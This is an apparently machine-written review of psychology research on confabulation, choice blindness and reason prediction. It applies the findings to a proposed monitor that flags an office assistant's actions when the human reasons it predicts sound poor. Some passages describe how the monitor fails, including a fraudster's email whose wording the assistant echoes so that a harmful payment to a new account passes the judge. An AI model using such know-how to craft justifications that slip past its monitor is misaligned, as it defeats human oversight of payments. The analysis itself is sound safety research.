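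Both sides agree that timing matters. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was there and fill the gaps from their theories. Timing therefore affects the records an assistant would learn from. In their shopping study, Wang and colleagues interrupted people immediately after they acted, which should have produced better reasons than asking them at the end of the week. If a manager explained three years of payments from memory, the assistant would mostly learn what managers usually say.

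Sandis (2015) argues in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* that the stocking study confuses the considerations a person acts on with other causes of what she does. No shopper's reason for choosing a pair of stockings was its position, but the position may have made the pair seem smoother to her, and she then chose it for its smoothness. In that case she was right about her reason, even though she was wrong that the pair was smoother. Sandis compares the mistake to moving from "the reason for the cow's death was BSE" to "the cow's reason for dying was BSE". *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that researchers have tested people's knowledge of what causes a decision process when they should have asked about the process itself.

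Sandis is right that the two questions differ, but the study can't settle whether he is right about the shoppers. They reported their reason correctly if the rightmost pair seemed smoother before they chose it, but made the reason up if they noticed its smoothness only when the interviewer asked. The judge would hear the same sentence in both cases. If the judge knew, as the shoppers did not, that the stockings were identical, the sentence would sound poor in both cases too. That extra knowledge would cause a false alarm, because preferring the last pair is normal behaviour.

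*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured self-knowledge more directly. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or pairs of films, with nine attributes listed for each option, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

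Morris, Carlson and colleagues also improved on the old comparison with observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out how that person had decided. The observers averaged about 0.63 for homes, compared with the participants' 0.80, and about 0.32 for films, compared with 0.57. The participants must have known something that their choices and common knowledge didn't reveal. In the studies of homes, 147 decision scientists and others in the field had predicted an average of only 0.44 for the participants' weights.

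About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. The setting is a larger caveat, because the participants chose from tidy tables, knew from the start that they should notice how they were choosing, and described a policy they had followed 100 times. The alarm depends on a reason given for one action by someone who was thinking about something else. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured explained the difference.

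Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, returned to the kind of influence that interested Nisbett and Wilson. In a set of experiments, they gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, then asked whether and how each bias had influenced them. The answers correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the real effects. They were much less accurate than the answers in the housing study, but they are evidence against the claim that people have no idea when a bias has affected them.

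Ordinary actions usually come with plausible reasons, whether people remember those reasons or infer them, so this dispute doesn't affect that premise. The premise about anomalous actions is better supported if people often know why they acted. A manager who phoned the supplier can report that particular memory, but she would have no such memory for a payment she would never have made. If her reasons came only from general theories about why managers pay invoices, they would fit the bad payment almost as well as the good one.

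### Good decisions without good reasons

People sometimes hold firmly to a judgment after running out of reasons for it. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy called this moral dumbfounding in a paper they circulated in 2000. In their best-known story, an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students who read the story said this was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, pointing out, for example, that the contraception ruled out a child with birth defects. Many students abandoned one reason after another but kept their judgment, saying they knew it was wrong even though they couldn't explain why.

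Disapproval of incest is very common, so an agent that models humans should predict it. The agent should also predict the remark about birth defects, which a judge who had read the story carefully would rate as a poor reason. That rating would raise a false alarm, because the agent had correctly predicted both the person's disapproval and the reason they gave.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that the students lacked reasons. Their own participants tended not to believe the story's assurance that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is also a reason. After Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone who had either reason and questioned the rest further, only one of the 53 participants was clearly dumbfounded.

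Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020) that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire doesn't show that the judgment was based on it. They counted people as having a reason only if they had also stated it in their own words beforehand, and they still found dumbfounded participants. This stricter test is closer to what the alarm requires, because the assistant has to predict what a person would say unprompted. A good reason that she would recognise but never think of will not appear beside the action.

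Royzman's objection still suggests that such cases are rarer outside the laboratory. The story rules out every practical worry by stipulation, but a manager in a real office has no guarantee that nothing will go wrong. If she feels uneasy about a harmless-looking request, she can usually say that it might cause trouble later, and she may be right.

Skilled people can also make sound decisions that they can't explain. Nisbett and Wilson cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". They also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, he walked past and set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds of this hint, by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. When Maier asked how they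 had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questions.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), the psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant who took his crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had little effect. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor they had been standing on then collapsed into a burning basement that none of them had known about. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. It emerged only in a careful interview that the room had been too hot, and the fire too quiet, for a kitchen fire of that size.

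"It didn't feel right" is a poor reason by most standards, and a strict judge would have held up the lieutenant's order to leave. A judge who asked only whether an experienced lieutenant might say that would have let the order through. But this judge would also approve a payment that an assistant justified by writing that the new account "seemed fine", since managers do say that. Knowing the person's record would help. Daniel Kahneman and Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuitions deserve trust when the environment has regularities to learn and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

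Even a small number of such decisions would add noticeably to the false alarms. Suppose that for 2% of the ordinary actions in the office example, the manager could say only that the action felt right or wrong, and that the judge flags all of them. If the judge still flags 5% of the other ordinary actions, the false alarms in 10,000 actions would rise from about 500 to about 690, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 1.4% to 1%. An office could avoid some of these false alarms by allowing cautious actions without a good explanation. The assistant could then delay a payment on a hunch, which usually does little harm, but would still need a good reason to send money to a new account.

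## Whether invented reasons can be told from genuine ones

Experiments on self-explanation rarely show that a particular person's reason was wrong. In Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, the stockings' position clearly affected the group's choices, but any one shopper might have been right about why she chose hers. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden avoided this problem by tricking people into explaining a choice they had not made, then looking for anything in the explanations that revealed the trick. If invented reasons usually sound worse than genuine ones, the alarm's judge could use that difference to detect them.

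### Explaining a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. On some trials, the experimenter hid a card showing the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed, the experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen photograph across the table, using a sleeve to cover the card left behind. The participant picked up the face they had rejected and immediately explained why they had chosen it.

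Each person made 15 choices and explained six of them, including three for which the photographs had been swapped. They knew beforehand that they would explain some choices, but not which. In 354 swapped trials, people noticed 46 swaps (13%) on the spot. The researchers later interviewed them, revealed the trick and let anyone who had suspected something pick out the suspect photographs. Including what came up in these interviews, people noticed at most 26% of the swaps. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more when the two faces were less alike. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

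Before revealing the trick, the researchers described such an experiment to participants who had not noticed the swap, and 84% of them said they would have noticed it.

The effect occurs with jams and teas as well as photographs. For *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and asked shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas. Each container had two compartments, so turning it upside down swapped the contents. The shoppers then sampled their supposed choice again and explained it. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), reports that 180 shoppers noticed about a third of the swaps. Receiving the chosen product as a gift didn't make them more likely to notice.

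### Listening for a difference

In the 2005 study, three raters who did not know which choices had been swapped scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for emotion, specificity and certainty. Explanations of swapped choices scored about the same as explanations of choices that had not been swapped. The averages were near the middle of each scale, so the scores were not alike merely because they were all low. The two kinds of explanation were also alike in length, tense and laughter, and in how often people could give no reason.

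One marker did differ, in that people questioned their own motives more often when explaining a swapped choice. But they did so in only 5% of those explanations, so a judge relying on this marker would miss the other 95%.

The content of the reasons was occasionally more revealing. Some people praised a feature that only the new face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A judge would need to know which face the person originally chose to tell that this reason was invented. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Anyone looking at the picture would find that strange. The alarm might detect a similar mismatch if the assistant proposed paying the new account but predicted that the manager would say, "I always ring the supplier before I change anything."

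In 2006, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler signs in explanations from a new group of 80 people. Each person had four seconds to study each pair of faces and explained six choices, giving 480 explanations. Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. Excluding those left 414 explanations, and the researchers excluded another 23 because of problems such as faulty recordings. This left 228 explanations of genuine choices and 163 of swapped choices.

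In one condition, the experimenter only asked for a reason, and people's answers averaged about 20 words. In the other, the experimenter nodded, smiled and asked follow-up questions to keep people talking for up to a minute, and answers averaged 97 words. The researchers hoped that longer answers would make any invented reasons easier to detect.

The researchers compared the transcripts on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, laughter, pronouns, tense, word length and variety of vocabulary. They also measured how much of each answer was about the choice, and it was roughly half for both kinds.

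Only two differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, both in the long answers. People used 8.9 nouns per 100 words when explaining a genuine choice and 7.8 when explaining a swapped one. For positive adjectives, the figures were 4.7 and 3.7. In a 97-word answer, the differences amount to about one noun and one adjective. The researchers found neither difference when they ran the same analysis on the 2005 transcripts.

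Testing 30 unrelated measures would produce one or two such differences by chance. A standard safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.0017. The results for nouns and positive adjectives had p-values of 0.019 and 0.016, so neither would be significant after the correction. The methods could find differences in these transcripts, since they found more than twenty between men's and women's answers.

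Counting words can miss a difference in meaning, so the researchers also used latent semantic analysis, which places words in a mathematical space so that those used in similar contexts are close together. They built a 150-dimensional space from a million words of Swedish text and placed each explanation at the average position of its words. They then measured the distance between the average explanation for a genuine choice and the average explanation for a swapped one.

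Any two groups of explanations will be some distance apart in meaning, so the researchers needed a baseline. They shuffled the explanations at random between the two groups 200 times, measuring the distance each time. They then subtracted the average shuffled distance from the real one and divided the result by the standard deviation of the shuffled distances. A large result would mean that the two groups differed more than expected by chance. Johansson reports that the analysis found no difference between explanations of genuine and swapped choices, but a large one between explanations given by men and women.

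### Comparison with lie detection

Like liars, people who invent a reason after a swap talk about something that did not happen. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Matthew Newman and colleagues, people gave true accounts and false ones, such as describing someone they liked as though they disliked them. Using software, the researchers found that liars used fewer first-person and third-person pronouns, fewer words such as "except" and "but", and more negative emotion words.

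Johansson and colleagues compared the pronouns and negative adjectives in transcripts of their two kinds of explanation and found no differences. They noted in 2006 that untrained people detected lies little better than chance, and that software working from language alone was right only about 60–65% of the time. They doubted that a program could separate their two kinds of explanation even that well.

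Lie-detection software has improved since then. In 2023 Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained a language model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans, and it outperformed earlier programs on the same kinds of statements. But a liar knows the truth and has to avoid saying it, which may leave traces in the wording. Someone who sincerely believes they chose the face in their hand isn't hiding anything, so a better lie detector might not help.

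Even a program that was right 65% of the time about both kinds of explanation would be a weak alarm, because its likelihood ratio would be 65 to 35, or about 1.9. Most of the flags raised by the imagined judge in the office example were false alarms, even though that judge had a ratio of 14.

### Limits of the comparison

Before their first experiment, the Lund researchers predicted huge differences between the two kinds of explanation. The results make such differences very unlikely, but the study could have missed smaller ones. It had 117 long answers about genuine choices and 82 about swapped ones. That gave it roughly an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% threshold, a single marker, such as the share of nouns, that could sort the long answers correctly 58% of the time. After the Bonferroni correction, a marker would have needed to sort about 61% correctly to have the same chance of being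 detected. These figures are approximate, partly because each person gave several answers. Several markers too weak for the study to detect might together have matched the accuracy of the lie-detection software of the time.

People may also partly invent their explanations of genuine choices. Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent way of knowing what a genuine report should look like. If people explain all their choices by looking at the photo in their hand and working out what they must have liked about the face, the two kinds of explanation will sound the same. Comparing them would then do little to show whether a judge could tell an invented reason from a remembered one.

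People seem to use what they appear to have done as evidence of what they chose. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, asked 80 people to drag a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials, the computer pushed the cursor off course and switched the faces' positions, so that people got the face they wanted through what looked like a wrong movement. They rejected that face 59% of the time, with great confidence. But this doesn't mean their ordinary explanations are pure guesswork. In the rental homes study described earlier, people knew considerably more about how they had chosen than observers could work out from their choices.

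Some explanations of swapped choices, however, may have been partly genuine. "She has a nice face" fits both faces, so a person who says it may be giving the reason for their original choice. A person may also change their mind on seeing the second face again. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) found that after a swap, people who later chose between the same faces again were more likely to choose the one they had originally turned down. Some of them may already have begun to like it while explaining why they had supposedly chosen it.

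This is a problem for testing a human-modeling agent by asking the person it imitates. If the office showed the manager a payment the assistant had made in her name and asked why she made it, she might sincerely defend it. It would be safer to ask her what she would do, and only then show her the assistant's proposal.

Nobody in the 2005 or 2006 studies rated how convincing the reasons were, which is the most important gap for the alarm. Emotion, specificity and certainty may all affect how plausible a reason seems, but a specific and confident reason can still be a bad one. The published examples at least suggest that neither genuine nor invented reasons would stand out. One person explained a genuine choice by pointing to the woman's "evenly sized irises", while another said a swapped face reminded her of a good friend.

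### Better questions and bodily signs

People may know more about their choices than a quick answer reveals. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 people. For one swapped choice per participant, the experimenter handed over the photograph face down and interviewed the participant for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them look at it. The experimenter asked them to recall the moment of choosing and describe how they chose, such as where they looked first and what happened next, but never asked why they made the choice.

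Participants noticed 20 of 25 swaps (80%) after these interviews, compared with 16 of 48 (33%) when the experimenter simply asked for a reason. These totals include swaps that people mentioned only at the end of the experiment. They noticed 8 of 25 and 5 of 48 as soon as they saw the photograph. The interviewer knew about the swap and could have given unintended cues, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. The interviews also gave people much longer to memorise the original face.

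The participants became better at noticing a swap, which is different from a reader being able to spot an invented reason. The method may still be useful. An office could have its assistant predict the manager's account of how she handled an invoice, as well as her reason for paying it. An account such as "I opened the supplier's file, saw that the number was different and rang Maria" contains details that a judge can check.

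A group based mainly at the University of Tübingen suspected that many people in these experiments notice the swap but say nothing. In the first experiment of *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. They reported 56% of the swaps while explaining their choices. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. The participants identified 115 of the 138 swaps (83%) they had not reported earlier.

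In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, as in the Lund studies, and later identified 20 of 68 unreported swaps (29%). They also wrongly identified about 9% of unswapped pairs as swapped, so some of their correct answers may have been guesses. People therefore often noticed swaps without reporting them when the photographs were distinctive, but did so much less often with faces.

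The researchers also measured people's pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. Pupils were wider after swaps, including swaps that people did not report. Using pupil size alone, the researchers correctly classified trials as swapped or ordinary 65.5% of the time in the first experiment and 60.8% in the second. Always guessing the more common kind of trial would have achieved about 51% and 54%. Pupil size did not predict whether someone would mention the swap.

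Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. One was visibly surprised by the first two swaps but gave reasons anyway. These people knew they had not chosen the picture, so they were not confabulating. They still found something to say in its favour, so the result is no more reassuring than confabulation would be if an alarm relies on such reasons being hard to find.

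Some people who don't report a swap have failed to notice it, rather than kept quiet out of politeness. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) describes an online experiment with 200 people. Those who received no warning missed 58% of the swaps, and those told to look for swaps still missed 24%, although they had good reason to report them. The Tübingen group acknowledges that its results may not fully apply to card tricks. Someone who sees the wrong picture on a screen can blame the computer, but someone holding a card has little reason to suspect that it has changed.

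In another experiment, Vogel scanned the brains of 57 people while they silently explained their choices. When people had missed a swap, their explanations came with extra activity in areas of the right hemisphere associated with understanding other people's minds, monitoring memory and controlling thought. No area was more active when they explained a genuine choice. Vogel suggests that people explain both kinds of choice by the same process of interpretation, but that it takes more effort after a swap.

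The results came from manuscripts that were unpublished at the time of the thesis, and they can be read another way. A participant who noticed the swap but kept quiet might have been wondering what the experimenter intended, which would also involve thinking about another mind. However, Vogel found that brain areas that respond to errors and unexpected outcomes were active when people reported a swap, while no area became more active when they missed one. That is hard to reconcile with the Tübingen group's finding that pupils widened whether or not people reported the swap.

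These studies suggest that the body can show a difference that doesn't appear in the words. This is little help to the alarm, because the judge has only a sentence the assistant wrote as something the manager might say, and can't measure her pupils.

### When invented reasons are visibly poor

Johansson and colleagues contrast choice blindness with the confabulation doctors see in patients, which is often easier to recognise. A patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder usually linked to long-term heavy drinking, may describe yesterday's work at the office after spending months in hospital. Such accounts are often so far from reality that anyone who checks the facts can see they are implausible explanations of the patient's behaviour.

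The listener does have to know the facts. A stranger on the telephone might believe the story about the office.

According to a long-standing view, confabulation fills a gap in memory. *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015), a post on the academic blog *Imperfect Cognitions*, applies this view to choice blindness. On this account, people may make false statements in support of a face they did not choose only if they have forgotten the important features of their choice. Petitmengin and colleagues' results fit this account, since their interviews helped people recover such memories.

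Some patients give poor reasons for odd actions, which is the pattern the alarm depends on. In a commentary on the 2006 text analysis, James Moore and Patrick Haggard discuss utilisation behaviour, a condition in which people use objects in front of them without consciously intending to. One patient, CU, noticed an apple and a knife that the examiner had left on the desk, peeled the apple and ate it. When the examiner asked why, CU said that it was there. Most judges would find that a weak reason for eating someone else's apple. But CU had brain damage, and a healthy person asked about the same action might easily have claimed to be hungry.

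### From swapped faces to bizarre actions

Choosing the swapped face would still have been an ordinary choice. The researchers matched the faces in each pair roughly for attractiveness, so a sensible person might have preferred either one, and almost any face has something to praise, such as the eyes or the hair. It is unsurprising, then, that people could explain a choice they hadn't made. Their success is good evidence that plausible reasons are easy to find for ordinary actions, but it doesn't show that they are equally easy to find for bizarre ones.

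The results are more troubling if the assistant is supposed to imitate one particular person. The participant had rejected that face seconds earlier, so choosing it was not what this person would do, even though many other people would. If a manager always books one courier, the assistant might book another and predict that she would say, "They were cheaper this time." The judge would probably accept this, because it is a common reason for a common kind of decision. The judge is likely to miss mistakes where the assistant does what some other reasonable person would have done, though many of these will be harmless.

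The payment to the new account is harmful, but it is more like a swapped face than a bizarre action, because managers routinely pay invoices on their due dates.

Choice blindness experiments also leave out many of the most informative cases. When people notice a swap, they usually object, and the researchers exclude that trial when they compare explanations. The remaining explanations all concern outcomes that people accepted or at least went along with. If more extreme swaps are easier to notice, the method will produce fewer explanations of them.

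Some evidence suggests that people accept fewer swaps when the outcome matters to them. In earlier work reviewed by the Tübingen group, children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. Adults caught almost every change to their answers about whether they had broken rules, for example by cheating in an exam. People were also more likely to notice changes to opinions they held strongly. If the manager would say "I'd never have done that" about a strange payment, an accurate prediction of her answer would be a clear warning.

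But people do not reject every important swap. The same review mentions experiments in which participants accepted reversed versions of their own answers to moral and political questions. The reversed opinion was usually one that many other people hold, so familiar arguments for it already existed. There would be no such arguments for paying an invoice twice or sending the firm's savings to a stranger.

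Johansson wrote in his thesis that it seemed impossible to swap pictures of Marilyn Monroe and Marilyn Manson without anyone noticing, but that it was still unknown how different two swapped pictures could be. The alarm needs a related experiment that doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Researchers could give office managers a mixture of payments they had made, payments another manager might reasonably make, and payments no sensible manager would make. The managers would write the best short reason they could for each one. Colleagues who knew the office, but not which payments were real, would then rate how convincing the reasons were. The share of low ratings in each group would show whether convincing reasons become harder to find as actions become stranger.

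## Whether models predict the reasons people give

The alarm's third premise is that the assistant predicts the reasons the manager would really give. Researchers have often tested whether models can predict what people choose, but much less often whether they can predict the reasons people give.

### Predicting choices without reasons

Centaur is the best-known general model of human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) released it publicly, along with its training data, in *Centaur*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on records of people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out the experiments in plain English by hand, with one participant's whole session in each transcript. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that the collection covers 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices.

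Each transcript describes what the participant saw and marks what they chose. During training, only errors on the marked choices counted. Centaur therefore learned to predict which option a participant would pick next, but its training never required it to give a reason for the choice.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that the model matched human behaviour more closely than the original Llama model and existing psychological models, even on some tasks outside its training data.

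Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the scale of this work but call Centaur a step towards a "model of behavior sans cognition". They argue that a theory of the mind has to rule out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if the data contained it, so its accuracy is weak evidence about how people decide.

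Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, support a similar criticism with an experiment. They described the two-step task, a standard test of how people learn from rewards, to other language models without training them on people's choices in it. Some of these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues warn against assuming that a machine and a person who produce the same output used the same process.

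The alarm requires only a prediction of what the manager would probably say, not a theory of the mind. But the criticism does undermine the hope that a model good at predicting people's choices must have learned how they decide and could therefore report their reasons. If very different processes can predict choices equally well, engineers have to test the reported reasons separately.

Centaur also did badly on a new task in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026). On each of 2 to 15 turns, the player presses one of four buttons, some of which may be unavailable, and the button shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and at the end the player names the unusual button. The 46 people who completed the study were right about 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the best possible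 player. Centaur performed near chance, no better than comparable Llama models. Most of its shortfall came from its final answers, which made poor use of the colours it had seen.

This tested playing the game, which is harder than predicting a person's next move from their earlier moves. The format may also have hurt Centaur, because its training transcripts put choices in double angle brackets, while the prompt that Guiomar and colleagues published puts them in quotation marks. Still, a human-modeling agent has to act on its own predictions, and it would encounter unfamiliar formats in an office too.

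The same study found that some language models matched people's success rate but tended to go wrong at a different stage. People lost only 1.5 percentage points through their choice of which buttons to press, but 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion at the end. Models that reasoned at length before answering lost an average of 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through their conclusions. An accurate account of how such a model played would therefore differ from a person's, even when both named the same button.

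### Training a model to explain its predictions

In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting what people would choose. They used choices13k, a large collection of choices between gambles. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, while option B has a 90% chance of paying $25 and a 10% chance of paying $92. Option B pays $31.70 on average, and about 71% of participants chose it.

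The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. For each of 13,102 training problems it wrote 12 answers, each containing some step-by-step reasoning and then a prediction of the share of people who would choose each option. Each answer earned a reward based on the prediction:

Reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

A prediction of 60% for the problem above would earn 0.89. An answer whose shares didn't add up to 100% earned nothing under this formula. The model could also earn up to 0.5 for laying out its answer correctly, with the prediction after the reasoning. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the 12 and lowered the probability of the others. The reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so training favoured a line of reasoning only if a good prediction followed it.

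Training reduced the model's mean squared error on 1,462 new problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, which cut the typical error from about 26 percentage points to about 12. Zhu and colleagues also trained two versions to predict the shares without reasoning, one of them by Centaur's method. These had mean squared errors of 0.0144 and 0.0155. None of the differences between the three trained models was statistically significant, so writing out reasons did not clearly improve or worsen the predictions.

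The reasoning affected the predictions. When Zhu and colleagues gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning and asked it to finish the answer, its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When they gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695. They removed the formal prediction from the end of the text before each swap, but some of the remaining reasoning may still have stated an estimate, so part of the effect could come from copying that estimate.

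The two models trained without reasoning also explained themselves when asked, but their explanations didn't help the untrained model at all, leaving it with errors of 0.0785 and 0.0728. An assistant trained on actions alone and asked for justifications later might therefore predict the manager's payments accurately but give reasons that contain nothing useful about them.

### Reasons for choices with a known cause

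Nobody knows exactly why the people in choices13k chose as they did. To see whether the model's reasoning would change to match the data, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with artificial ones whose cause they knew. In one version, every choice was for the option with the higher expected value (average payout). The model soon learned to write mostly about expected values. It still mentioned risk aversion occasionally, although none of the artificial choices were made to avoid risk. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the prompt was responsible, because it still described the task as predicting what people would choose.

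In another version, the artificial population preferred options with fewer possible outcomes and ignored the amounts of money. The model predicted these choices very well, and its reward rose towards 0.97 out of 1. But complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the most common themes in its reasoning. The model still wrote more often about several other causes, none of which influenced the choices.

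These results suggest that what a model learns from people's behaviour changes the reasons it gives, but that much of what it says is what it would have said anyway. Similarly, an office assistant might learn that the manager never pays an unconfirmed account, but still explain her payments with what managers usually say about invoices.

The reasoning also gave readers little sign of how much the predictions had improved. Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, compared the reasoning from before and after training on human choices, with the final predictions removed. They judged the later reasoning more reasonable 61.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference, although training had cut the predictions' squared error by almost four-fifths. Ratings by another language model, GPT-4.1, rose slightly at first and fell slightly towards the end of training.

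A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, predicted much less accurately when it had to give reasons, with an error of 0.0526 compared with about 0.016 when it learned to predict the shares directly. Zhu and colleagues think its predictions probably suffered because its reasoning failed to calculate and compare expected values. A firm using a weak model might therefore have to choose between accurate predictions and explained ones, though the much stronger models available in late 2026 should do this arithmetic easily.

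The main limitation for the alarm is that nobody compared the model's reasons with anything the participants said. The prompt told the model to act as a psychological theorist, and it wrote about risk aversion and expected value in people generally. A participant would be more likely to say "I fancied a shot at the $92." Predicting reasons like that is a different task, and the model had no examples to learn it from.

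### Reasons people gave for buying sunscreen

In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) collected people's own reasons for comparison. They showed 94 women in India descriptions of three proposed sunscreens: an Ayurvedic one for 499 rupees, a dermatologist's for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. Each woman rated from 1 to 5 how likely she was to buy each product, then wrote why. This produced 282 judgments.

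Language models sorted the written reasons into seven categories, including price, trust in the evidence and fit with a daily routine. They recorded +1 for a category if the woman gave it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gave it as a reason not to, and 0 if she did neither. For example, saying that the Korean sunscreen was too expensive to use every day would count as −1 for price. The models didn't see the ratings.

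Pandey and Jajoo first tested whether the reasons helped to predict the ratings. A simple statistical model that used the product's features and each woman's background, personality and sunscreen habits was wrong by 0.863 points on average. Adding the women's coded reasons reduced the average error to 0.625 points. The women wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, so some may have been justifying a number they had already picked. Even so, the reasons contained information about each woman's rating that her background didn't.

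Next, a language model tried to predict each woman's reasons from the product description and the same facts about her, without seeing anything she had written about the product or how she had rated it. Pandey and Jajoo tested this on 30 difficult judgments by putting different sets of reasons into the statistical model:

| Reasons used to predict the rating | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
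| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Real reasons shuffled between judgments | 1.853 |
| Predicted by the language model | 2.276 |

The predicted reasons were worse than no reasons, and worse even than reasons that mostly belonged to other judgments. The language model identified 62.5% of the categories the women had used, but only 21% of the categories it listed were ones they had used. It did not get the full set right for any judgment.

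The simulated reasons often sounded plausible. Their most common fault was repeating the product's selling points as if they were the customer's reasons, which Pandey and Jajoo call concept echoing. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin well enough, but a simulated customer may count them as an attraction because the product description presents them as one.

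The study is small and covers one kind of product. The 30 judgments were chosen for their difficulty, so the model would probably do better on typical ones, but the alarm also has to work in difficult cases. In a separate test, reasons taken from survey answers written by another language model, Gemma 4 31B, also often made the predictions worse.

Echoing would be especially dangerous in an office because a fraudster can write the justification that the assistant echoes. Suppose the email that comes with the false invoice says, "We have moved to a new bank for faster processing. Please update your records." An assistant that echoes its input would pay the new account and predict that the manager would say, "They've moved to a new bank, so I updated our records." This sounds far better than the remark about the due date. To catch it, the judge would have to notice that every fact in the sentence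 came from the email.

Pandey and Jajoo also had Gemma read what the woman had written about the other two sunscreens, then answer the survey as a sceptic, as an enthusiast and as someone in between. Picking the best of these answers with hindsight gave much better predictions than averaging them, but rules that picked an answer using only information available beforehand did little better than averaging. An assistant may likewise be able to write several things a manager might say, including the correct one, but be unable to tell reliably which is correct.

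### Asking for the reason first

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 843 people in a US survey about affordable housing. The survey asked about one development two miles from the respondent's home and another an eighth of a mile away. The researchers told the models which political party each respondent supported and whether that person rented or owned their home, then had the models answer the same questions.

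Three of the models answered in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. Cai and colleagues made 360 comparisons per model between the choices given alone and those given in each of the other formats.

| Model | Choices that differed when the explanation came after | Choices that differed when the explanation came first |
|---|---|---|
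| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The models' answers were partly random, so a few choices would have differed anyway. The middle column shows roughly how many. Randomness may account for most of Phi's changes, but very few of Gemma's. Explaining first made Gemma's and Qwen's answers less favourable to the housing on average, while Phi's moved in both directions about equally.

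The explanations also mentioned distance more often when they came before the choice than when they came after it, by 14 to 34 percentage points depending on the model. A model that has just written about how close the building would be may then give closeness more weight, but Cai and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the changes. They point out that nobody has checked whether people's answers would shift in the same way.

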